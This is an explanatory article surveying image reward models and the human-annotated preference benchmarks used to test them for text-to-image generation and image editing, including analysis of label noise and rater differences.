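# How well human-annotated benchmarks for image editing and text-to-image reward models track human preference

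## What image reward models do and how a benchmark tests them

An image reward model is an AI model that scores AI-generated pictures as a stand-in for human judgement. It takes a picture and the request behind it, and usually outputs a single number, which should be higher the more a person would like the picture. Developers rely on these scores because image models produce far more pictures than anyone can look at. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with the company's products. Research projects face the same limit on a smaller scale. Bhatnagar (2026) generated 258,048 images for the main study in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, while the three people who checked results by hand produced 6,371 labels.

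Researchers use human-annotated benchmarks to test whether a reward model's scores match human judgement. These benchmarks are collections of image pairs in which people have already marked the picture they prefer. Researchers run the reward model on the same pairs and count how often it gives the higher score to the picture people preferred.

### Generating an image and editing one

In text-to-image generation, the user writes a description, called a prompt, and the model generates a picture to match. In instruction-guided editing, the user supplies a picture and says what to change. According to the survey *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024), earlier editing methods needed a description of the finished picture rather than an instruction such as "Remove the hat." The survey names InstructPix2Pix as the first system to learn editing from human instructions. Many current models do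 both tasks. Tencent's *WeLM-Image* (2026), for example, generates a picture from text when given no reference images, and edits or combines reference images when given one or more.

Edits are harder to score than images generated from text alone, because a good picture can be a bad edit. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) pointed out in *InstructPix2Pix* that a text-to-image model asked for a cat and then for a black cat may well draw two quite different animals. That is harmless in text-to-image generation, but it is a failure for someone who wanted their own cat recoloured, and it can be detected only by comparing the new picture with the source image. A reward model for editing therefore needs three inputs (source image, instruction and edited image), which is why Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) call the task "inherently tri-modal" in *EditReward*.

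Three qualities matter in an edit. Instruction following is how fully the edit carries out the instruction. Consistency is how well it preserves everything the instruction did not mention. Visual quality is how plausible, free of defects and attractive the picture is. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) divides consistency into preserving the regions outside the edit and preserving the identity of the edited object. For example, removing a man's hat should not change his face. Consistency does not apply to text-to-image generation, because there is no source image to preserve.

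Instruction following and consistency can conflict. An editing model that returned the source image unchanged would be perfectly consistent but would not follow the instruction. InstructPix2Pix has a separate setting for each quality, and when Brooks and colleagues plotted the trade-off, outputs that stayed closer to the input image contained less of the requested change. Consistency also seems harder to score automatically. In *EditScore*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that general-purpose vision-language models (language models that also take images as input) scored instruction following better than consistency, and attributed the difference to the fine-grained comparison of two images that consistency requires.

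### Judges and trained reward models

The quickest way to get a reward model is to prompt a general multimodal language model, such as GPT-5 or Gemini, to score images. A model used this way, without special training for the task, is called a judge. *Unified Thinker* (2026) describes a typical set-up for editing, in which the judge receives the images before and after the edit, the instruction, and a description of the intended outcome. It rates consistency, match with the instruction, and visual plausibility in whole numbers from 1 to 5, and the developers combine the three ratings into one score. A judge can also compare two candidate images and pick the better one without scoring them.

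A trained reward model is a model fine-tuned to score or compare images. Wu and colleagues started with an open vision-language model and added a reward head, a small network that turns the model's internal representation of an edit into numbers. They then trained the combined model on more than 200,000 human-labelled pairs. Luo and colleagues instead trained EditScore on scores from GPT-4.1, which are cheaper than human labels but pass any bias in GPT-4.1 on to the new model.

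Neither kind is better in every respect. Judges need no labels, but Luo and colleagues considered the strongest commercial ones too expensive to query throughout a training run, and found the signal from even a 72-billion-parameter open model too inaccurate to train on. Fine-tuning improves agreement with human preferences but can make a model worse at checking what is in an image. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, compared HPSv3, a widely used trained reward model, with the general model it was built from. They used the general model as a judge by taking the probability that it answers "Yes" when asked whether an image is a good image of the prompt. Fine-tuning raised agreement with human preferences on one test set from 56.6% to 66.8%, but lowered accuracy on Winoground from 83.4% to 66.9%. Winoground tests whether a model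 can match an image to the right one of two captions that describe the same things in different arrangements.

### From scores to preferences

Most human labels are comparisons. A person says that image A is better than image B, and nobody says that A deserves a 7.3. The usual bridge between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write $r(x,c)$ for the score of image $x$ under request $c$, and let $x_w$ and $x_l$ be the winning and losing images of a pair. The probability that a person prefers $x_w$ is then

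$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

For editing, $c$ stands for the source image and the instruction together.

If a reward model gives one edit 2.0 and another 1.2, the difference is 0.8. Since $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$, the formula predicts that about 69 people in 100 would choose the first edit. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102.0 and 101.2 also give 69%. A score by itself therefore has no fixed meaning, and the raw scores of two reward models are not comparable.

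To train the model, developers collect pairs with human labels and adjust the model to make those labels as probable as possible under this formula, which means minimising the average of $-\log P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c)$. In the example, the penalty is 0.37 if people preferred the first edit and 1.17 if they preferred the second, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first general-purpose reward model for text-to-image preference, trained in this way. Later work keeps the principle and adds detail. For instance, EditReward replaces the single fixed score with a predicted mean and uncertainty for both instruction following and visual quality.

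### Four uses for the scores

The most direct use of a reward model is to rank image models. A researcher gives them the same prompts and compares the average scores the reward model assigns to their images. Xu and colleagues ranked six models this way and got the same order as human rankings, whereas CLIP, an older measure of how well an image matches a text, misplaced several. Six models is a small sample, though, and part of the ranking was easy because the best model won 507 comparisons and the worst won 74.

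Reward models also filter training data. Wu and colleagues scored 46,000 editing examples with EditReward and trained an editing model on the 20,000 with the highest scores. On a standard editing test, the model scored 6.44 out of 10 before training, 6.78 after training on the full set, and 7.09 after training on the filtered set. Training on only the top 10,000 gave 6.94, so the stricter filter helped less. GPT-4o graded the edits, so these scores show improvement by its standard and are only indirect evidence of improvement by people's.

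Best-of-N selection puts the reward model to work after training. The image model generates N outputs for one request, and the system keeps the one that the reward model scores highest:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x_1,\dots,x_N} r(x_i, c).$$

Picking the best of N outputs doesn't require retraining the image model, but each request takes about N times as much computation. The reward model must also distinguish between similar-looking outputs. *PosterReward* (2026) reports that one trained reward model, UnifiedReward, often gave different posters identical scores, which made it useless for choosing among eight. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge and shown all the candidates at once, tended to pick the first poster if it was good enough.

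Reinforcement learning changes the image model itself. The model generates images, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring images more likely. The usual objective is the average score minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The training happens once, and generating each image afterwards takes no more compute than before. Bhatnagar estimates that 1,000 GPU-hours of such training use less compute overall than best-of-16 selection after about 134,000 requests. The reward in that study was an automatic check for objects, colours and positions, not a model of preference. Generation and editing often need different rewards. *DreamLite* (2026), a small image model for phones and similar devices, was trained with HPSv3 for generation and EditReward for editing.

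### A benchmark in miniature

A benchmark consists of preference pairs. Each pair has two outputs for the same request and a label marking the one people preferred. The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs on which the reward model ranks the human-preferred output higher. Here is an invented benchmark of five editing pairs.

| Instruction | Score of the edit people preferred | Score of the other edit | Difference | Agrees with people? |
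|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hat | 2.0 | 1.2 | +0.8 | Yes |
| Make the car red | 0.9 | −0.4 | +1.3 | Yes |
| Change the sign to read OPEN | −0.3 | 0.6 | −0.9 | No |
| Turn day into night | 1.5 | 1.4 | +0.1 | Yes |
| Add a second dog | 0.7 | −1.6 | +2.3 | Yes |

The reward model agrees with people on four pairs of five, so its pairwise accuracy is 80%. Guessing would give 50% on average. The night scene, decided by a margin of 0.1, counts as much as the second dog, decided by 2.3. Scores from different rows never meet: it does not matter that the losing edit of the hat outscored the winning edit of the car. (Benchmarks differ in how they handle ties and groups of more than two images, and the choice can move the result a good deal.)

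Five pairs are far too few to judge a reward model, because random guessing would get four or more right about 19% of the time. Even with 1,000 independent pairs, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about ±2.5 percentage points, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one reward model is better than another.

### Why a test set needs cleaner labels

A preference dataset is a collection of preference pairs for training reward models. A benchmark has the same form but is used for testing, so its pairs must stay out of training. One labelling project can supply both. Xu and colleagues collected 136,892 comparisons over 8,878 prompts, set aside 466 prompts for testing, and used the rest for training. They took the test prompts from annotators who agreed more often with the researchers, rather than drawing them at random.

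Training can tolerate a fair number of wrong labels. Suppose one label in five is wrong, at random. If 90% of people would prefer image A to image B, the labels for such comparisons will favour A only 74% of the time. A reward model trained on enough of them will learn too small a gap between the two scores, but it will still score A higher.

A benchmark with the same fault misleads much more directly. A perfect reward model would score only 80% on it. Two reward models that agree with people on 90% and 80% of pairs would score 74% and 68%, so a ten-point gap shrinks to six and becomes harder to distinguish from noise. Consistent errors are worse than random ones. If annotators consistently overlook small changes to the background of an edit, for example, a reward model that also overlooks them gets credit for it, and adding more pairs does not help.

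### Three conditions for a valid benchmark

A benchmark first needs reliable labels. Different annotators should mostly agree on each pair, and they should judge it carefully. EditReward-Compass, a 2026 editing benchmark, kept a pair only if all five annotators who checked it agreed.

The pairs must also resemble those the reward model will compare in use. In best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning, all the candidates for a request come from one image model, so the reward model has to rank same-model pairs, whose differences can be slight. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* criticises earlier editing benchmarks for pairing outputs from different models. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) found that judges agreed with people up to 12% less often on same-model pairs. Pairs from different models are still the right test for a reward model used to rank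 models.

The last condition is that a higher benchmark score should predict better results when the reward model is used in practice. Hu and colleagues report a strong correlation between scores on their benchmark and the quality of images chosen by best-of-N selection. Reinforcement learning is a harsher test, because the image model learns to do whatever raises the score, including things that no benchmark pair covers. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million human votes, then trained an image model to maximise that reward alone. The score kept rising, but the images' actual quality soon levelled off and then fell.

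## What counts as human preference for an image

In most benchmarks, a label records which of two pictures a person would pick overall for a given request. Instruction following, consistency and visual quality are narrower criteria, and a person can rate a picture on any of them without saying which picture they prefer overall.

A weighted sum is a simple way to relate the narrow qualities to the overall choice. Write $q_k(x,c)$ for how well image $x$ does on quality $k$ under request $c$, and $\lambda_{p,k}$ for how much person $p$ cares about that quality. The overall value of the image to that person is then

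$$U_p(x,c) = \sum_k \lambda_{p,k}\, q_k(x,c),$$

and the person prefers whichever image has the higher $U_p$. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses a formula of this kind to predict the choices of individual users. Real choices are probably less tidy, since one grotesque flaw can sink a picture that is good in every other way. But the formula does bring out what an overall preference adds to separate ratings, namely the weights. Two people who agree about every quality of two pictures can still choose differently.

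### Three hard cases

If an edit removes a man's hat as asked but slightly alters his face, it rates well on instruction following and poorly on consistency when the two are scored separately. Wu and colleagues had annotators give only two ratings, and their guidelines put "exclusivity", the avoidance of unprompted changes, under instruction following. An edit that removes the hat but noticeably alters the rest of the picture can therefore get 2 out of 4 for instruction following. Scores for "instruction following" from two benchmarks may not measure the same thing. Overall preference also depends on who is looking. The man's family would probably reject the edit, while an annotator who has never seen him might not mind.

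An image can be beautiful but ignore the prompt. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) introduced HPDv2, a large text-to-image dataset whose annotators ranked images by preference. The paper notes that both attractiveness and the match with the prompt may influence the ranking, so each annotator has to decide how much a missing object matters. Beauty alone is a poor guide to preference when the prompt is specific. In *TASTE* (2026), Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues had professional designers compare pairs of AI-generated posters, logos and similar work on nine criteria, including whether the requested text appeared and was spelled correctly. LAION-Aesthetic-V2, which scores images without using the prompt, gave the designers' choice the higher score in only 41.1% of those pairs, below the 50% expected by chance.

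The last case is a tie. Say edit A gets 4 for instruction following and 2 for visual quality, while edit B gets 3 for both. Their averages are equal, but B wins if edits are compared by their lower rating. Wu and colleagues treat such a tie as two opposed preferences instead of indifference. They put the pair into the training data twice, once with each edit as the winner, and report that this made training steadier.

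On GenAI-Bench (votes), a set of human votes on generated and edited images, EditReward got 63.97% using the average of its two scores, 59.96% using the lower score and 59.63% using the sum. The sum and the average of two scores always rank a pair of edits the same way, so differences of this size can evidently come from how the model was trained. The higher result for the average than for the lower score therefore doesn't show whether people trade one quality off against another or judge by the worst flaw.

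### How people and models weigh the qualities

A more direct approach is to collect overall and specific ratings for the same pairs. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, an AAAI conference paper by Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2026), did this with more than 40 AI researchers as raters. They compared pairs of images from 14 open image models on a five-point scale, giving an overall rating and six specific ones: aesthetics, style, artifacts (visible generation faults), anatomy, composition (whether things are where the prompt puts them) and object adherence (whether the image has the objects requested).

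The overall ratings correlated strongly with every attribute except object adherence. The authors suggest that people may care relatively little about object adherence. Both pictures may also have usually contained the right objects, so this attribute would rarely distinguish them.

Several general models then did the same task as judges. The two best were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's overall ratings correlated closely with object adherence, the one attribute that hardly mattered in the human ratings. GPT-4o's ratings of the six attributes were almost unrelated to one another, whereas people's ratings of some attributes, such as composition and object adherence, tended to be correlated. The study concludes that judges match people's overall ratings but weigh the attributes differently.

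GPT-4o's overall ratings had a correlation of 0.461 with people's, where 1 would be a perfect match. PickScore, a small trained reward model, reached 0.498. These correlations are moderate, so the judges were only roughly "aligned" with people. The conclusion about weighing also needs some care, because a person who rates one pair seven times may let a general impression influence every answer. This would produce strong correlations whatever the person's real priorities.

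A second experiment avoids that difficulty by testing attributes separately. The researchers rendered 3D human bodies, half of them with joints bent in impossible ways, and asked whether each was anatomically correct. A human evaluator was right 78.2% of the time. Five general models scored between 47.7% and 52.0%, no better than guessing, and tended to reject valid but energetic poses such as kicking a football. The human scored 99% and GPT-4o 75.2% at judging whether one object was above, below, left or right of another. These are models from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. But a model can still pick the right image for the wrong reason, and a benchmark with overall labels will show this only if it has enough pairs in which each image is better on a different quality.

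### Omni-RewardBench: stating the criterion

Another option is to specify for the reward model which quality matters. In Omni-RewardBench, the benchmark from *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), each pair has a free-text criterion, and the label records which output is better by that criterion, or that they are equal. The benchmark has 3,725 pairs across nine tasks involving text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Of these, 509 are text-to-image pairs, with images from 27 models, and 229 are editing pairs, with edits from ten mostly older systems such as InstructPix2Pix.

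Three PhD students, all co-authors of the paper, did the annotation. They wrote several criteria for most pairs of outputs and discarded 23% of the samples because the criterion was too vague or too specific. All three then labelled each remaining sample independently, and they removed a further 15% on which they could not agree. Jin and colleagues argue that explicit criteria leave less room for cultural or individual differences, so it matters less that the annotators were so few and so alike. This is convincing for some criteria and less so for others. One of their text-to-image criteria is "balanced composition" in the face of an owl-like character, and people could reasonably disagree about that. The benchmark also lacks the evidence of such disagreement, because the disputed samples were removed.

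A stated criterion can change which edit is better. In one example, the instruction is to replace a coffee with a beer, and the criterion is that the beer should be clearly recognisable, with visible foam and the right colour. The annotators chose edit B, whereas GPT-4o chose edit A on the grounds that B had several glasses of beer and had altered other parts of the picture. That is a sensible objection about consistency, but the criterion was about whether the beer was recognisable.

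The table gives accuracy in per cent for a selection of models. In the columns with ties, a model must also recognise when two outputs are equal. UnifiedReward 1.5, HPSv2 (published with HPDv2) and Omni-RewardModel-BT (trained by Jin and colleagues) are trained reward models. The others are judges.

| Model | Text-to-image, with ties | Text-to-image, without ties | Editing, with ties | Editing, without ties |
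|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.33 | 69.61 | 69.87 | 73.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.69 | 70.75 | 65.94 | 72.46 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 60.51 | 70.29 | 69.43 | 70.05 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 59.14 | 68.48 | 65.94 | 71.50 |
| HPSv2 | 63.85 | 73.70 | 55.02 | 60.87 |
| UnifiedReward 1.5 | 58.35 | 67.57 | 45.41 | 50.72 |
| Omni-RewardModel-BT | 58.35 | 67.12 | 58.95 | 65.70 |

Small gaps in this table mean little because there are so few pairs. The margin of error is at least ±4 percentage points for text-to-image and ±6 for editing, and it is probably wider because several criteria often apply to the same two pictures.

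The large gaps are more informative. In editing, the judges are well ahead of the trained reward models. This is unsurprising for HPSv2, which was built to score text-to-image output. In text-to-image, HPSv2 has the highest accuracy of any model tested, although its training labels were overall preferences from 2023. It should have done worse if the stated criteria often conflicted with overall preference, so most of the criteria probably favour the picture people would have chosen anyway.

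Jin and colleagues also asked each judge for its preference without any criterion, then separated the pairs where this matched the label from those where it did not. When the judges were given the criterion, their accuracy was lower on the mismatched pairs, by 26.32% for GPT-4o-mini and 18.50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that judges struggle to set their own preferences aside. Some of the drop would have happened anyway, because the mismatched pairs will include many that are hard to judge.

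### Whose preference it is

Pick-a-Pic is a dataset of votes by people on images made from their own prompts, so the voters know what they wanted. However, they chose to take part and may not be representative of other people. Paid annotators judge requests that other people wrote, so they have to guess the intention. The HPDv2 paper describes its raters as "average annotators rather than experts". Specialists, such as AI researchers or designers, are more likely to notice faults and may also care about them more than other people do.

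In studies that compare these groups, the groups mostly favour the same images. Parthasarathy and colleagues had college students rate some of the same pairs as the AI researchers, and the two groups' ratings had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.88, depending on the attribute. *PrefGen* (2025) presents a method for generating images to suit a user's taste and compares its results with those of rival methods, using first experts and then 50 people recruited online. Both groups preferred PrefGen's images, the online group by wider margins (a 97.33% win rate against one rival). Such lopsided comparisons are a weak test of whether the groups agree. The paper also says that crowd participants rely more on surface cues such as colour and style, which is plausible, but win rates can't confirm it.

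Existing reward models agree poorly with the designers in TASTE, but this reflects the difficulty of the comparisons as well as any difference between designers and ordinary annotators. The best of nine models, HPSv2.1, was trained on more than 640,000 comparisons of AI-generated images, yet it agreed with the majority of five designers on only 54.3% of pairs. The images came from four strong, recent image models, and the designers often disagreed about them. Based on the vote splits that Zhu and colleagues published, two designers picked the same image about 58% of the time, and one designer would match the majority of the other four about 60% of the time. (The paper's own figure is 74.1% because it includes the designer's own vote in the majority.)

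Taste also varies between individuals. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe et al., 2026) collected about 70,000 ratings of some 5,000 generated images, with 15 people rating each image. HPSv3 predicted which of two images had the higher average rating 67.7% of the time, and which one a particular person had rated higher 64.3% of the time. The gap is small because much of taste is shared. But when two people disagree about a pair, a single score must be wrong about one of them. Maerten and colleagues trained a model that also uses information about the user. On such pairs, it was right 61.4% of the time for people in its training data and 55.2% of the time for new people.

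Other researchers have tried to learn what each person cares about. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a model that infers a user's criteria from past choices and applies them to new pairs. *Personalize at Test Time* fits the weights in the formula above separately for each user, and predicts about 90% of the choices of simulated users. Those users chose by the same formula, so the result shows that a limited number of comparisons is enough to recover the weights, but it isn't evidence that real people choose that way.

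There is less evidence about culture. *CulturalFrames* (2025) recruited between 25 and 83 annotators in each of ten countries, but it studied whether images meet cultural expectations, and a person could find a picture of a wedding inaccurate and still like it.

### From matching labels to tracking preference

Suppose a reward model agrees with the labels on pairs it has never seen. To conclude that it tracks human preference, one also has to assume that:

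1. people's preferences are stable, so the same person would give the same label another day;
2. the raters stand for the users whose preferences matter;
3. one label captures the preference.

The main objection to treating these labels as stable preferences is that many record a choice between pictures the rater liked about equally. Maerten and colleagues had people rate images one at a time on a sliding scale, then inferred preferences from the differences. When they left out pairs with similar ratings, their model's accuracy rose from about 66% to nearly 80%. They conclude that much of the error on close pairs came from random variation in the ratings. This evidence is indirect, and a more direct test would be to give the same people the same pairs some weeks apart. The best reply to the objection is that the instability is mostly confined to close pairs, so a benchmark can drop them or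 average over several raters. Either works, but dropping close pairs often removes the ones that matter most in best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning.

**Representative raters.** Reward models can reflect the outlook of a particular group. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that the race and gender of the people in a picture predict its reward score, even in sets of images designed to vary only those attributes. Users' age may matter too. When Maerten and colleagues used their model to steer images towards younger users' taste, the colours became more saturated.

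However, different groups of raters largely agree on which images are better, and there is some evidence that individual tastes overlap. Maerten and colleagues optimised images for each of six people and then asked those people to compare them. The participants preferred images optimised for someone else to the unoptimised originals, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. The equivalent figure for images optimised for the participant personally was 57%. With only six people, these figures are rough, but they suggest that people share some taste and that the personal part is about as large as the shared part. Raters can therefore stand in for users when judging which image model is better on average, but they are a weaker substitute when judging which of two good pictures a particular user would want.

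Zhu and colleagues object that a single label doesn't show why a rater chose it. A poster with the right layout but the wrong colours may get the same label as one with the right colours but the wrong layout. Labels can also reflect qualities that nobody asked about. According to *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026), individual raters favour images with attractive faces, and reward models trained on human preferences inherit the bias. The researchers tested this with 16,000 edited photographs of faces, using the neutral caption "a photo of a face" for reward models that needed one.

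The argument for a single overall label is that choosing a picture means weighing everything at once. Separate ratings don't show how much each quality matters, and a system that has to return one image needs a single ranking. If users like attractive faces as much as raters do, a reward model that favours them is tracking preference accurately, and the objection is to using preference as the target. Zhu and colleagues accept that for photographic images a few objective cues, such as plausible anatomy and a match with the prompt, decide most comparisons, so one label captures most of what matters. Their objection to a single label is strongest for graphic design, but it also applies to editing, where instruction following and consistency can conflict.

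## Existing preference datasets and the faults in their labels

The labels in preference datasets come from paid annotators, visitors to a voting site, and users judging pictures generated from their own prompts. Most early datasets cover text-to-image generation. Large collections of human judgements on edits appeared only in 2025.

### Text-to-image datasets from 2023

ImageRewardDB, the dataset used to train ImageReward, takes its prompts and pictures from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts people gave Stable Diffusion (an open image model from 2022) and the pictures it generated. Xu and colleagues selected 10,000 dissimilar prompts, each with four to nine pictures. Over two months, annotators from a professional labelling company rated each picture on its match with the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, then ranked all the pictures for each prompt by preference. Inspectors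 checked every annotation and sent invalid ones back. The final dataset has 136,892 pairs of pictures over 8,878 prompts.

Ranking is an efficient way to get pairs, because a ranking of $k$ pictures gives $k(k-1)/2$ of them, or 36 for nine pictures. But these 36 pairs are not separate judgements, so one badly misplaced picture can make eight of them wrong.

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected choices from users of a web app. A user typed a prompt, saw two pictures, and chose one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected picture with a new one and asked again, until the user changed the prompt. Each pair therefore has a single vote, from the person who wrote the prompt. The version used in the paper has 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users, and 500 examples each for validation and testing. According to *FestDPO* (2026), the second version has 851,293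 pairs over 58,960 prompts. All the pictures come from versions of Stable Diffusion or models derived from it.

To police anonymous voting, Kirstain and colleagues required a Gmail or Discord login, limited how many choices each user could make, and banned users who judged implausibly fast. They could not control which prompts people repeated. *Human Preference Score v2* reports that 34.9% of the examples in Pick-a-Pic use a prompt that occurs more than 50 times, although these make up only 4.7% of the distinct prompts. Kirstain and colleagues gave these examples less weight in training and allowed each prompt only once in the test set.

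HPDv2 was designed to have more varied pictures and cleaner prompts. About 15% of DiffusionDB prompts name the artist Greg Rutkowski, and some contradict themselves, for example by asking for a Renaissance oil painting that is also hyperrealistic. For HPDv2, ChatGPT rewrote such prompts as plain sentences, and captions from a collection of photographs were added. The rewriting makes the pictures easier to judge but removes things that users asked for. One prompt for the goddess Isis in the manner of two named painters became a request for a "regal depiction" of her that named no painters.

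Fifty labellers and seven quality checkers worked on HPDv2. In the training set, one person ranked each group of four pictures, which gave 645,090 comparisons. In the test set, ten people ranked each of 400 groups of nine or ten pictures, which gave another 153,000 comparisons but covered only 15,300 different pairs. Repeated labels for a small test set therefore make up almost a fifth of the published total of 798,090. The training pictures came from DALL·E 2, CogView2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion, along with real photographs. The test set added pictures from five more image models.

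### Early human labels for edits

*GenAI Arena* (Jiang, Ku and colleagues, 2024) describes a public voting site that opened in February 2024. Visitors enter a request, or press a button for a ready-made one, then compare the outputs of two unnamed models and vote for left, right, tie or "both are bad". GenAI-Bench (votes) is the cleaned set of these votes, with one vote per pair. It has about 1,700 votes on text-to-image generation and 900 on editing, plus some on video. A safety filter removed more than half of the text-to-image votes, mostly because of sexual prompts.

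The edits come from nine methods. Six adapt a general image model without training it for editing, and the other three, including InstructPix2Pix, were trained on example edits. Pick-a-Pic has the advantage that its voters judge images made from their own prompts. These votes have only part of that advantage, because a voter could use a button to get a ready-made request instead of writing one.

The other early sets are also small. *EditHF-1M* (Xu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports that ImagenHub has 1,432 edits made by eight models from 179 source images. Each edit has three ratings of 0, 0.5 or 1, a scale that Wu and colleagues consider too coarse to capture small differences in quality. AURORA-Bench has 2,000 edits made by five models from 400 source images. It focuses on instructions that involve actions or reasoning, so it may not represent everyday requests. HIVE, which used human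 feedback to train an editing model, supplied about 3,600 comparisons.

### Larger collections from 2025 and 2026

HPDv3 has 1.17 million comparisons of 1.08 million images. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) assembled it in *HPSv3* from three sources. They generated images from HPDv2 prompts, and from descriptions of high-quality photographs so that annotators could compare generated images with real ones. They also collected choices that Midjourney users had made on Discord.

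For the first two sources, between 9 and 19 people judged each pair. To qualify, applicants had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Ma and colleagues then trained HPSv3 only on those pairs whose labels scored at least 95% on their measure of confidence. The Midjourney choices had no such check, because each comes from a single user.

Annotators can answer hastily even when the procedure is careful. Ma and colleagues publish timings for two image pairs. Annotators took 9.6 seconds on average for one and 5.7 seconds for the other, and the fastest answer took less than a second, which is too short to read a prompt and compare two pictures. Two pairs are too few to show how common such answers were.

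EditReward-Data, the training set for EditReward, was the first human-labelled image-editing dataset of its size. Wu and colleagues took 9,557 instructions with source images from existing editing collections and an internal set. More than half came from EmuEdit. Six editing models from 2025 produced 12 candidates for each instruction. Annotators rated seven randomly chosen candidates per instruction from 1 to 4 for instruction following and visual quality.

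One expert rated each image. Each of the 9,557 groups of seven images yields 21 pairs, for a total of 200,697, which matches the published figure of over 200,000. These pairs come from only about 67,000 rated images, so the dataset contains less independent human judgement than the number of pairs suggests, and one misjudged image can affect six pairs. The dataset is still far larger than the earlier editing datasets.

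The same caution applies even more to EditHF-1M, published in March 2026. Xu, Duan and colleagues used 23 editing models to produce just over a million edits from 44,300 source images. Three annotators ranked each image's group of edits separately for visual quality, match with the instruction, and preservation of the source. If they disagreed too much, three more people ranked the group again. The researchers averaged the rankings and derived 29.1 million preference pairs from them. A group of 23 edits has 253 pairs, so all the groups have at most 11.2 million, and the published total must count many pairs under more than one of the three criteria.

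EditHF-1M also has ratings for about 49,400 of the edits. Five people rated each of these edits, or fifteen if the edit was in the test set. Nobody gave an overall preference. Xu, Duan and colleagues instead calculate an overall score from the visual quality score $S_v$, the instruction score $S_e$ and the preservation score $S_p$:

$$S_{\text{all}} = S_v^{0.3} \times S_e^{0.4} \times S_p^{0.3}.$$

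The researchers gave the instruction score the largest exponent because they consider it the most important. The separate scores are human judgements, but the researchers chose how to combine them.

### Labels made by models

Human labels are expensive, so some developers use models to label the data instead. VisionPrefer, a text-to-image dataset from 2024, has 1.2 million preferences covering several qualities. ADIEE, from 2025, has more than 100,000 labelled examples for image editing. Wu and colleagues warn that the labels in both may reflect the biases of the models that generated them.

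These biases matter because a model that labels a whole dataset repeats them throughout. One person's taste for saturated colours has little effect on a dataset labelled by a thousand people. But if a single model provides all the labels and cannot recognise impossible joints, like the general models that Parthasarathy and colleagues tested, the labels will contain no useful information about them.

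Model-made labels can still be useful for training. In tests by Wu and colleagues, a scorer trained on ADIEE agreed with 60.0% of the human editing votes in GenAI-Bench, about the same as GPT-5 did as a judge. But a benchmark with such labels would measure agreement with the labelling model, and would favour any reward model trained on labels from the same source.

*RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines human and model labels. Its reward model writes a list of weighted criteria for each request and then scores both images against it. To create training examples, the researchers told Gemini 3.1 Pro which image people preferred and asked it to produce criteria and scores. They discarded an example if Gemini's scores contradicted the human choice. This keeps the examples consistent, but it may also remove human preferences that Gemini cannot explain.

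### Wrong labels and mismatched images

Kan and colleagues found that some pairs in GenAI-Bench had the wrong images or the wrong preference label. They removed ties and "both are bad" votes from the text-to-image part and had three experts relabel the remaining pairs. They kept a pair only if all three experts agreed with the original vote. The table shows accuracy in per cent for six models before and after this check. The first two are judges and the others are trained reward models.

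| Model | All clear votes | Verified votes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.9 | 84.8 | +10.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 66.2 | 77.0 | +10.8 |
| RubricRM-Gen-9B | 74.1 | 84.5 | +10.4 |
| HPSv3 | 70.9 | 81.0 | +10.1 |
| HPSv2 | 68.8 | 78.1 | +9.3 |
| UnifiedReward-9B | 69.2 | 72.8 | +3.6 |

Most models scored about ten points higher on the verified votes than on the original ones, but UnifiedReward-9B gained much less. It went from slightly ahead of HPSv2 to more than five points behind, so the faults in the labels affected the order of the models as well as their scores.

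Kan and colleagues do not say how many pairs they removed, but the rise in Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 73.9% to 84.8% implies a rough minimum. If the model was wrong on every removed pair, they removed about 13% of the pairs. If it was right on half of them, they removed about 31%. Not all of these pairs had wrong labels, because the experts' check also removes close comparisons on which sensible people disagree. The verified set is therefore easier as well as cleaner.

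Jiang and colleagues reviewed 350 votes from all three parts of GenAI-Bench and set aside 17 for unsafe content and 30 for technical faults. They considered 231 of the remaining 303 votes clearly reasonable, 21 wrong and 51 "vague", meaning that a different vote would have been just as defensible. They conclude that the data are reliable because 93% of these 303 votes were at least defensible. That standard is fair for an opinion poll, but a benchmark needs a right answer for each pair, which a vague vote does not provide. Leaving aside the unsafe items, 102 of 333 had a technical fault, a wrong vote or a vague one. This is about 31%, close to the estimate above, though the match is partly luck because this review included videos and ties.

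GenAI-Bench may look worse than other datasets only because two groups of researchers have checked it. Like GenAI-Bench, Pick-a-Pic relies on single votes from the public, and its size makes a full check impractical.

### Pictures from outdated models

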